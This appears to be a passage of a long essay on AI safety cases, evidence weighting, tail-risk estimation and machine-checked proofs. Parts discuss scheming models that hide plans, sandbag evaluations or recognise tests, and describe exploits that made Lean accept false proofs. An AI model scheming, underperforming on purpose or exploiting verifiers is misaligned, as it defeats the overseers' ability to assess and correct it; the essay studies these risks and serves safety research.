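This covers one kind of attacker, one method and one target. To argue that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, the developer would need similar branches for other combinations. Goemans and colleagues start with the least demanding attacks, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. They cannot test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so for those they rely on monitoring and a plan to take the model offline quickly. They admit that a developer would have strong commercial reasons not to carry out that plan.

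The whole case is an *inability argument*, meaning that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. By 2026 this argument no longer worked in cybersecurity for the leading models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that without safeguards, people could use the model's abilities to cause serious damage. A developer in that position needs what Goemans and colleagues call a *control* argument, meaning that the safeguards prevent the harm. Most of the evidence then has to be about the safeguards. For example, Fable 5 passes queries on some topics to a less capable model, so Anthropic would have to show that dangerous queries rarely fail to be passed on.

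### How much a piece of evidence is worth

It is not enough for evidence to fit a claim. It should also be hard to square with the claim's being false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a measure that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on breaking codes in the Second World War. For a claim C and a piece of evidence E, the weight of the evidence is

log [ P(E|C) / P(E|not C) ],

where P(E|C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E|not C) is its probability if the claim is false. Positive weights support the claim, negative weights count against it, and a weight of zero means that the evidence is irrelevant.

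Take two pieces of evidence for the claim that the model cannot help a novice. For the first, an outside team spends two months trying to get the model past the limit, using the best available tools, and fails. For the second, the model refuses when a tester asks it to write a virus. An incapable model would very probably produce either result. But a capable model would probably also refuse, since developers train models to refuse such requests. With made-up but plausible probabilities and logarithms to base 10:

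| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside team fails | 0.90 | 0.03 | 30 | 1.48 |
| Model refuses | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.08 |

Someone who starts out 50% confident in the claim should become about 97% confident after the first result, but only 55% confident after the second. Confidence depends on the starting point as well as the weight of the evidence, so someone who starts at 10% would end up at only 77% after the outside team's failure.

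If pieces of evidence are independent, their weights add up, and 19 refusals would outweigh the outside team's failure. Independent here means that once we know whether the claim is true, one result doesn't help predict the next. But a capable model that refuses one request for a virus will almost certainly refuse the same request in 18 other wordings, so the extra refusals add almost nothing. Tests that share a designer, a format or a hidden assumption can easily fail to be independent too.

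Evidence can lose all its relevance to a claim when requirements change. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers have thoroughly checked a tool that judges whether test results are correct, but they checked it against the previous version of the system, and the requirements have since changed slightly. The check would have come out the same whether or not the tool handles the new requirements correctly, so it carries no weight for the claim that the tool does. The wording of evidence also matters. "The system passed 1,000 tests" is true of almost any system if nobody counts the failures along the way, whereas "The system passed 1,000 tests in a row, with no other failures" would be much less likely if the system were unreliable.

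Despite the formula, Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against assigning numbers. They prefer "low", "medium" and "high", and think the main benefit comes from having to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. This is sensible where the probabilities would be guesses, but the finished case may then not yield a number.

### Expert judgement, tests and proofs

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and sorted the evidence in them into seven families, with criteria of quality for each. Three of the families matter most to the dispute between proof and argument:

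| Kind of evidence | What makes it good | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | Experts from varied fields who show their reasoning and state their uncertainty and disagreements | Depends on what the experts can imagine |
| Tests, including statistical ones | Representative inputs, repeatable procedures, wide coverage of the conditions of use | Cannot guarantee behaviour in conditions unlike those tested |
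| Formal results | Sound proofs, trustworthy tools, a close match between the mathematical model and the real system | Needs fixed, exact premises |

In the worked case, the first subclaim rests largely on expert judgement, because only people who know real attacks can say whether the exercises resemble them. The third rests on tests. There is no obvious way to replace the judgement or the tests with a proof. A proof could help with a control argument, for example by showing that every query passes through the safeguard before it reaches the model. It would be far stronger evidence of that property than any number of tests, since a proof checker hardly ever accepts a proof of something false, but it would be no evidence that the safeguard recognises a dangerous query.

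The other four families are comparisons with other systems, calculations from risk models, records from actual use, and studies of a network's inner workings. Lee and colleagues found three common faults in the studies they reviewed. Many authors argued that a system was no worse than some baseline without showing that the baseline was safe. Many did not state how independent, recent or repeatable their evidence was. At most about a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after release, although developers keep updating their models.

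### A review of a real safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it were at least as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had at least basic *situational awareness*, roughly the ability to find out facts about itself and its surroundings and use them. Tests on proxy tasks suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

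Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and others reviewed this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The team of six spent about four person-months on the review. They judged that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show stealth or awareness on these particular tasks. They found only weak support for the more important claim that the model lacks the stealth and awareness it would need in actual use.

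Much of the problem was that the tests were not independent. DeepMind ran eleven tests of situational awareness, but in nine of them the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. A model that understands its situation well might also fail because it gives up easily or uses tools badly. In real use, the prompt or a stored memory might supply the knowledge that the tests required the model to discover. The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests provided much support. They also found no argument ruling out that the model had underperformed on purpose.

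The reviewers challenged the other half of the argument by citing two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent unintended orders for 45 minutes. Both required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks, with no stealth. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers used as a mark of severe harm. These were accidents, but a saboteur could presumably make the same change and pass it off as a mistake, so the CrowdStrike example still seriously weakens DeepMind's premise.

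The reviewers used the likelihood comparison described above but did not report numerical weights, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two team members who weighed the evidence found that the exercise made them think carefully but that its outputs were "not directly useful". The reviewers had set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case for any real decision or had meant it only as research. They praised the case as unusually explicit, which made its weak points easy to find.

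Some of the same people then tried to build on DeepMind's case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026). They imagined a robot maker that wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. DeepMind's argument was of little use to this customer because it relied on Google's own staff overseeing the model and concerned only severe harm, whereas the robot maker wanted to keep losses below $10 million. So the researchers wrote a new case around checks on the agent's code. Its top claim had a target of 1 in 10,000, but they recorded as an open defeater that nobody had derived this figure or assessed how much confidence it deserved. They ended up changing the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in better controls and evidence. They also expect inability arguments will probably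 stop being viable for the most capable models.

### What developers and regulators do in 2026

Developers' public documents now contain many parts of a safety case, although they don't always use the term. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic uses eight numbered claims to argue that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. One claim is that undiscovered, severe misalignment broadly affecting a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four subclaims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the actual training process, and direct assessment of the models. Another claim, that the analysis of threats is sufficient, serves as a side claim. The limitations section lists what are in effect defeaters, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

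The headings of these claims give likelihoods in words, not numbers. Each of the four subclaims is rated "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", while the claim they support is rated "very unlikely". This can be legitimate, because several separate reasons for doubt can add up to a strong one, but only to the extent that the four lines of evidence are independent. Readers also cannot check how the verbal ratings were combined. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Readers cannot tell from these words whether the probability doubled or rose a hundredfold.

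Anthropic's decisions on biological weapons show how such an argument works at a threshold. A model reaches the company's CB-1 level if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached the first level but not the second. Three weeks later, in the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), it reached the same verdict on the newer model. It argued that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying.

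In November Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic released the model in two forms, as it explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2. The release therefore rests on an inability argument for the creation of new weapons and a control argument for known ones.

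A model's weaknesses are strong evidence that it cannot replace an expert if a model that could replace one would not show them, but weaker evidence if better prompting or tools would remove them. "Some uncertainty" could mean 2% or 30% doubt, and for a weapon that might kill millions, those figures could call for very different safeguards.

Outside evaluators use similar language. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, was uncertain but thought it "unlikely" that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. METR worked without payment, using access to the model and some information from Anthropic. It drafted the summary, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final version. This makes the summary better evidence than a company's own word, but not fully independent of the company.

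Goemans and colleagues defend using words rather than numbers. They argue that nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical risk thresholds for frontier AI, and that tying test scores to such a threshold would suggest rigour that does not exist. They concede that words leave a lot of room for interpretation, and suggest that later work could attach a probability to each claim.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept from their most capable models, and to estimate the probability and severity of each harm. They may give these estimates as numbers or as verbal ratings such as "unlikely". They also agree to send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies releasing the model and describes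 foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. This report resembles a safety case with its defeaters.

### Whether AI developers have borrowed only the name

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think safety cases for frontier AI have drifted from the practice they come from. In other industries, engineers start the case when they start the design and maintain it until the system goes out of use. They identify hazards first, and the case records what they did about each one. Writers on frontier AI concentrate on release, and argue mainly that tests of the finished model found nothing dangerous enough to prevent it. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of careful decisions throughout their development, not just because they don't crash in tests.

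They also point to errors of form. The template by Goemans and colleagues, for example, attaches evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument step to explain why the evidence is sufficient. These errors matter because the argument for using safety cases in AI relies on their record in other fields. If developers adopt the name without the methods, that record no longer supports their use in AI. The result may be what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues also discuss the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's related worry that writing safety cases has bad effects on people's thinking, and that developers would do better to concentrate on gathering evidence.

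Part of the drift is justified. Before this criticism appeared, Lee and colleagues argued that engineers cannot list all of an AI model's hazards before it runs, because developers discover many of its abilities only after training. Goemans and colleagues chose to focus on release decisions, but noted that earlier ones, such as whether to train a model at all, also need assurance.

Neither point excuses the lack of evidence about how developers work. Like Feakins and colleagues, the reviewers of DeepMind's case, one of whom co-wrote *Assurance 2.0*, criticised this lack. They found nothing in the case about how the company controls changes to a model, who has the authority to stop a deployment, or whether the staff who run the tests are competent. A developer can document all of this without understanding the inside of a neural network. It can also record what it did during training to limit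 the model's dangerous knowledge, such as which texts on biological weapons it left out. A mistake in those training records is unlikely to have the same cause as a mistake in the tests of the finished model, so adding the records would strengthen the case more than adding another set of similar tests.

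## The case for estimates that fall short of proof

Some failures are too rare to show up in tests but common enough to matter. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that when people query models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviour will occur. Yet a tester who ran a model a million times would have only about one chance in a thousand of seeing a failure that happens once in a billion uses.

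One response is to estimate the probability from the system's inner workings and accept a best guess where nobody can prove a bound. Its main advocates are at the Alignment Research Center, a research group led by Paul Christiano. Yoshua Bengio and others instead propose an AI system that weighs many theories about the world and blocks any action that is too dangerous according to a plausible theory. They prove a bound, but it holds only with a stated confidence and under assumptions that would be hard to meet in practice.

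### Independent until shown otherwise

Suppose a network does something catastrophic only when three internal conditions, A, B and C, hold at once, and each holds on one input in a thousand. If we don't know how the conditions are related, a natural first guess is to multiply their probabilities: 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) takes this approach, treating quantities as independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise, and then revising the estimate. If an engineer discovers that A and B always occur together, perhaps because the same earlier part of the network triggers both, the estimate rises to 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶.

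| What the engineer knows, besides the three probabilities | Estimate | What the engineer can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10⁻⁹ | Between 0 and 10⁻³ |
| A and B always occur together | 10⁻⁶ | Between 0 and 10⁻³ |
| All three always occur together | 10⁻³ | Exactly 10⁻³ |
| A and B never occur together | 0 | Exactly 0 |

Three conditions cannot all hold more often than any one of them does, so 10⁻³ is a sound bound from the start, and later discoveries can only tighten it. The first estimate is a million times lower, so it is far more useful if it is right, but relying on it is also far more dangerous if it is wrong.

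New facts may show that a premise of a proof is false, but they cannot invalidate the derivation. The estimate of 10⁻⁹ also depends on the conditions being unconnected, which nobody has established, so a single new fact can overturn it.

Mathematicians often reason this way. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions a heuristic argument for Fermat's last theorem that Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam gave in 1971, more than twenty years before Andrew Wiles proved the theorem. Christiano and colleagues use the example of twin primes, which are primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. About one in ln *N* of the numbers up to *N* is prime. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about *N*/(ln *N*)² twin pairs up to *N*, and infinitely many in all. Correcting for known connections between the two events raises the estimate by about 30%. But the same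 reasoning also predicts, with probability 1, infinitely many pairs of primes that are one apart. In fact, 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even.

Christiano and colleagues themselves conclude that a heuristic probability allows for chance, but not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection. The probability is part of the claim and comes with no measure of confidence in the claim itself.

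"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" (2022) proposes a counterpart to the proof checker, called a *heuristic estimator*. It would take a statement and any number of arguments, and always return a best guess. The paper lists six properties the estimator should have. For example, repeating an argument or adding an irrelevant one should not change the answer. At the time, no known estimator had all six.

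They did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because they expect some to make it worse. Suppose a catastrophe requires three events, A, B and C, each with probability 10⁻³. Treating them as independent gives an estimate of 10⁻⁹. If A and B always occur together but C never occurs with them, the catastrophe is impossible. Someone who learns only that A and B occur together will raise the estimate to 10⁻⁶, further from the true value of zero. Whoever selects the arguments can therefore influence the result without saying anything false, which is a worry if that person wants to release the model.

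### Rare outputs in small language models

The Center wants to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without having to find an input that causes it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of SHA-256, a widely used function that scrambles data into 256 bits. Treating its steps as independent suggests that a random input produces an output of all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. If a network misbehaved only on such inputs, no practical search would find one, but the probability could still be estimated in a few lines.

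Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested both approaches, searching for inputs and reasoning without them. They used small language models with one, two or four layers and eight random processes for generating inputs. Each method estimated how often a model would produce one particular *token*, a word or piece of a word, as its next output. The true probabilities ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, and each method could run the model only 65,536 times. With that many runs, plain sampling has about an even chance of finding the most common of these tokens at least once.

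*Importance sampling* searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for the search. If a tenth of the inputs it tries produce the token, and the search made each of those inputs a million times likelier than normal, then each success counts for a millionth and the estimated probability is 10⁻⁷.

*Activation extrapolation* works even when no run produces the rare token. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the numbers inside the network just before the output, and fits a probability distribution to them. The estimate is the share of that distribution in which the model would output the token. One version splits each record into a part that makes the token more likely and a remainder, then pairs every first part with every remainder. This turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion combinations, but it assumes that the two parts are independent.

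Both kinds of method did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. This was a setback for the Center's position, because importance sampling, unlike the other kind, has to find bad inputs.

Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the result less clear. They observe that importance sampling often finds no successes for the rarest tokens and so estimates their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in real use. Parulekar and Liu scored the methods without this adjustment. They also introduced a method that approaches a rare event in stages. For example, a probability of 10⁻⁶ can be reached through six steps of one in ten.

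When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, the new method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized much more, the method that pairs up parts could do better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating the chance of a catastrophe is better than underestimating it, but a tendency to overestimate does not guarantee an upper bound. The event in both studies was also very simple, a small model producing a single token. A catastrophe caused by a large model would be far harder even to define.

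### Matching and beating sampling

After these experiments, the team moved to simpler networks and more theory, according to Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025). It also adopted a standard for success, which the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls the *matching sampling principle*. This is a conjecture that every type of network has an estimator that does at least as well as sampling in the same computing time, if it is given a suitable explanation of how the particular network is built. The estimator must be "mechanistic", a word the Center has not formally defined. Roughly, it must deduce the answer from the network's structure and never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

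The explanation may be as long as the network itself, and no human needs to understand it. The Center differs here from most researchers who study the insides of neural networks, who hope to explain at least parts of them to people. *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how knowing the structure of a problem can reduce the number of samples needed. If three independent events each have a probability of one in a million, sampling needs about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate how often all three coincide, but someone who knows that they are independent needs only about three million.

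The Center first matched sampling on problems simpler than neural networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) covers several of these, including the chance that a random point satisfies a list of random geometric constraints. The largest result is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026), which presents a method that beats sampling on a class of neural networks. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) are basic networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The paper's MLPs had random weights, as networks do before training.

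The method starts from a known distribution of inputs and works out the averages, spreads and correlations of the numbers in the first layer. It uses those to work out the same quantities for the second layer, and so on to the output, without ever running the network on an input. It can also track more complicated relations among several units at once, which takes longer but reduces the error.

For a network with *n* units per layer and a small enough target error ε, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε², and the new method takes time proportional to *n*/ε². The theorem covers networks of a fixed depth whose units apply polynomial functions. In experiments on networks with a more common kind of unit, four hidden layers and a width of 256, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version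 did worse than sampling.

The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. Sampling with 5,695 runs is useless for estimating probabilities well below one in 5,695. With a similar amount of arithmetic, the new method had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower, around two in a million. Wu and colleagues prove accuracy only on average over random networks, so their theorem alone would not justify trusting the estimate for any one network.

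An untrained network also has no practical use. The Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes the result as part of a "base case". Relations that are negligible in a random network can become important through training, and the current method would miss them. The same post adds that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, despite doing less arithmetic, because nobody has optimised the code.

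The next step is to find structure as training creates it and pass it on to the estimator. Mike Winer admits in the Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that in June 2026 the Center still had no complete solution to any interesting case of this step. He writes that continued failure to solve even toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) divides the programme into two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining what a trained network does is not much harder than training it, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to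 twelve months.

### Guarantees that hold only in the end

Some methods come with a proof that the estimate will eventually be right. For example, a program might work through a system's possible inputs and add up the probabilities of those that cause a failure. If it ran forever, the total would approach the true failure probability. If the total so far is 0.0001, the proof of convergence doesn't limit how much the untried inputs could add. But if the program also records that the inputs it has tried make up 99% of all use, the rest can add at most 0.01. Someone can then use the sound bound that the true probability lies between 0.0001 and 0.0101, even though the calculation is unfinished.

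*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves one result of each kind. It starts from the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, but assumes that nobody knows which world model is correct. The system gives a starting probability to each of a list of candidate models, or theories. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in, so theories that predicted the observations well become more probable. Each theory also implies a probability that a proposed action will cause harm.

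Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If the committee takes an average, the others can outvote that member. Going by the most pessimistic member is safe, but some member may always expect disaster. Both results therefore depend on finding a theory that is pessimistic but still plausible.

The convergence result assumes that the observations are independent draws from an unchanging source. For each theory, the system multiplies the theory's current probability by the probability of harm it predicts, and picks the theory with the highest product. After some number of observations, which the theorem does not specify, the probability of harm predicted by the chosen theory is never below the true probability.

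For rare harms, *N* could be very large. Take two theories that agree on everything except that the first predicts an accident once in a million observations and the second predicts none. After a million observations without an accident, the odds on the first theory have fallen only to about 37% of what they were. If the first theory is true but started with a low probability, the system may favour the second until an accident happens.

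### The bound for a finite time

The other result doesn't need independent observations, and it holds from the first one onwards. The procedure has three steps:

1. Rank the theories from most to least probable.
2. Keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every theory above it.
3. Find the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories predicts for the action, and block the action if this exceeds a set limit.

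Let δ be the chance of error that people will accept. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the figure in step 3 never falls below the true probability of harm for any action.

The proof relies on a limit to how far misleading evidence can lower the true theory's probability. Suppose that probability starts at 1%, so its inverse is 100. Under Bayes' rule, the inverse does not rise on average as observations arrive, so it has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 2,000, twenty times its starting value. The true theory's probability therefore has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.05%, in which case any α below 0.05% keeps the theory on the list.

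Now suppose there are a hundred theories that each start at 1%, and set δ at 5% and α at 0.04%. After some observations, three theories hold nearly all the probability:

| Theory | Current probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Second | 4.9% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Third | 0.1% | 1 in 5 |

The average prediction, weighted by probability, is about one in 5,000. The third theory is unlikely but still above the cut-off, so the procedure uses that theory's prediction of one in five. With a limit of one in 1,000, a system that used the average would act, but a system that used this procedure would not.

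There is still a 5% chance that the true theory has dropped off the list. To reduce this to one in a million, the system would need an α below 10⁻⁸, which means considering theories with a probability of about one in a hundred million. Some of those will probably predict harm from almost anything.

The result holds only if the true theory is on the list with a starting probability above zero. The list may be infinite if its entries can be numbered, but the starting probabilities must then shrink towards zero, so no single α is small enough for every theory that might be true. Someone must also supply a definition of harm or data about it, and the system must compute the probabilities exactly. A real system would approximate them with a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues list the effect of the network's errors as an open problem. Until somebody bounds those errors, the probabilities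 the system computes in practice are also estimates.

The procedure was tested on a simple game. A player repeatedly chooses among ten options with unknown average payoffs, for up to 25 turns, and the game "explodes" if a payoff is too high. There are 1,024 theories about the payoffs, so 95% confidence requires an α below about one in 20,000. Even in this simple game, when α was close to zero, as a strong guarantee requires, the procedure blocked almost every action, which prevented most explosions but earned the player little. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions.

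### Whether an estimate can carry a safety decision

An estimate of one in a billion is of little use on its own to a regulator who permits at most one catastrophe in a million uses, since the true figure may be one in a thousand. The Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) gives an example where the error can be far larger. A catastrophe requires 20 features of a network to be active together, each with a probability of one in a hundred. Assuming the features are independent gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰, but if a single cause activates all 20, the probability is one in a hundred.

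*Competing with sampling* contains an even more awkward example. Suppose an estimator has found no structure in a network that takes 100-bit inputs, and its initial estimate is that the output is always 0. The network is then run on a hundred inputs and outputs 1 every time. Since the estimator may not assume that other inputs are similar, its estimate of the fraction of inputs that give 1 should be 100/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. If an output of 1 meant catastrophe, this would be the estimated probability of catastrophe for a system that had failed every test. The Alignment Research Center replies that a network which always outputs 1 must have a short explanation, and that an estimator with that explanation would get the answer right. This is reasonable as mathematics, but a safety engineer cannot assume that someone has found the explanation.

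The Center's main answer to the objection is that an estimate can be useful without being accurate. It worries most about a model that behaves well in training and plans to cause harm later. Such a model would occasionally mistake a training exercise for a real opportunity to cause harm, whereas a harmless model would almost never cause a complicated catastrophe by accident. The two models' probabilities of catastrophe should therefore be so far apart that even a crude estimate could distinguish them. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* concedes that this approach requires a reliable automatic detector of catastrophes, which nobody yet knows how to build.

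The argument also fails if the estimator's errors are concentrated in the dangerous models, as they may well be. A hidden plan is the sort of structure that an estimator might overlook. Developers would make the problem worse if they trained a model to lower its estimated risk, as the Center hopes they eventually will, because training could reward structure that the estimator misses. *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that an adversary could probably scramble a network so thoroughly that no one could learn anything useful from the finished weights. The Center proposes to address this by watching the whole training process and recording structure as it forms.

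The Center also intends its estimators to have error guarantees eventually. Under the conjectured matching sampling principle, an estimator's average error would be no larger than that of sampling for the same computing time. This guarantee is weak for rare failures. With the computing time of a million runs, an estimate close to zero would still be compatible with a failure rate of about one in a million, much like a million tests without a failure. The Center expects its estimators to do far better on trained networks because these have so much structure, but this is a hope that the conjecture does not cover.

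The objection is therefore right about decisions to release a model. A low estimate of the risk with no error bound should add little confidence, especially if the model's developer chose which arguments to include. The objection is weaker when the estimate is high. If an estimator identified three conditions that could together cause a catastrophe, engineers could look for those conditions directly, and they would have good reason to delay the release while they did, even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

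## Whether a machine-checked proof can be trusted

A proof improves on an estimate only if it is valid, and AI now writes proofs far too long for people to read. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's last theorem that AI had produced in 11 days. Confidence in such a proof depends almost entirely on the program that checked it.

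### How a kernel checks a proof

Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns Lean, the most popular *proof assistant* (software for writing and checking formal proofs) among mathematicians. A proof in Lean is an expression, and the kernel works out what that expression proves. Suppose the library already contains two facts. Fact *f* is that for every whole number *n*, if *n* is a multiple of 4, then *n* is even. Fact *g* is that 12 is a multiple of 4. The expression "*f* 12 *g*" then proves that 12 is even, and the kernel checks it as follows:

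1. It puts 12 in place of *n* in *f*, which gives "if 12 is a multiple of 4, then 12 is even".
2. It checks that *g* is exactly the condition needed, "12 is a multiple of 4".
3. It concludes "12 is even" and compares this with the theorem that the author claimed.

If the proof used a fact about 15 in place of *g*, the second step would fail and the kernel would reject the proof. A kernel that skipped this check in even one unusual situation would let someone use a fact about one thing as a fact about another, and so prove something false. Since a contradiction implies every statement, one missing check can be enough to "prove" any theorem.

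Faults in the rest of Lean, including the parts that search for proofs and expand people's shorthand, cannot make a false theorem pass as long as the kernel checks everything itself. A small kernel leaves less room for mistakes. Paulson (2026) complains in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Lean's kernel contains too much. Its rules for defining new data structures are built in, whereas HOL Light, an older proof assistant, derives such rules from a few basic axioms. Those derivations are tedious to write, but they lie outside the kernel, so a mistake in them cannot produce a contradiction.

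### The false proofs of 2026

In March 2026 a search with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of a false statement that were accepted by the checker of Rocq, another proof assistant. Patrick Hulin, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a fault in Lean's kernel that Lean's developers fixed on 22 July, according to Lean's release notes (2026). To exploit it, an attacker had to run a hostile program in the same process as the kernel, and anyone able to do that already had cruder ways to get a false proof accepted.

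The next fault was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Nobody has proved this or found a counterexample. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the fault. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes the fault in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), and writes that the developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

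The fault was in one of the built-in rules that Paulson would rather keep out of the kernel. Lean's users can define new kinds of object in terms of existing ones, such as a tree that keeps its branches in a list. For such a definition, the kernel builds an auxiliary copy of the inner type, here the list. If the inner type has a parameter that it never uses, the parameter does not appear in the copy, and the kernel did not check what the author had put there. Kumar's proof had something invalid in that position. Lean's ordinary input system would have caught this, but the definition went straight to the kernel.

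Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to look for more faults. Lean's release notes for 21 August (2026) describe several fixes that followed from this and other work:

- To save time, the kernel remembered which expressions it had found equal and joined up the results. If A equalled B and B equalled C, it treated A and C as equal, although its own direct test of A against C could return "no". The result of a comparison therefore depended on which comparisons came before it. An OpenAI agent built two false proofs out of this.
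- The kernel could mistake a mathematical statement for ordinary data, and so skip a check that applies only to statements.
- Lean counts how many places refer to each object in memory. The counter had 32 bits and could overflow, much like the absolute-value function described earlier. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to corrupt the kernel's data and obtain a false proof.

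The last of these was a fault in the software that runs the kernel, and that software is part of the trusted base even when every rule in the kernel is correct.

In September the security company Trail of Bits published its own "proof" of Fermat's last theorem, short enough to fit on one screen. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that it exploited a mismatch between Lean's two versions of a function for extracting part of a text, not a flaw in the kernel. When asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the version that defines the function for proofs returned nothing, while the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean lets an author settle a question by running compiled code if the author accepts the compiler as an extra assumption. Trail of Bits used both versions to "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which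 any statement follows, including Fermat's last theorem.

### What the defences catch

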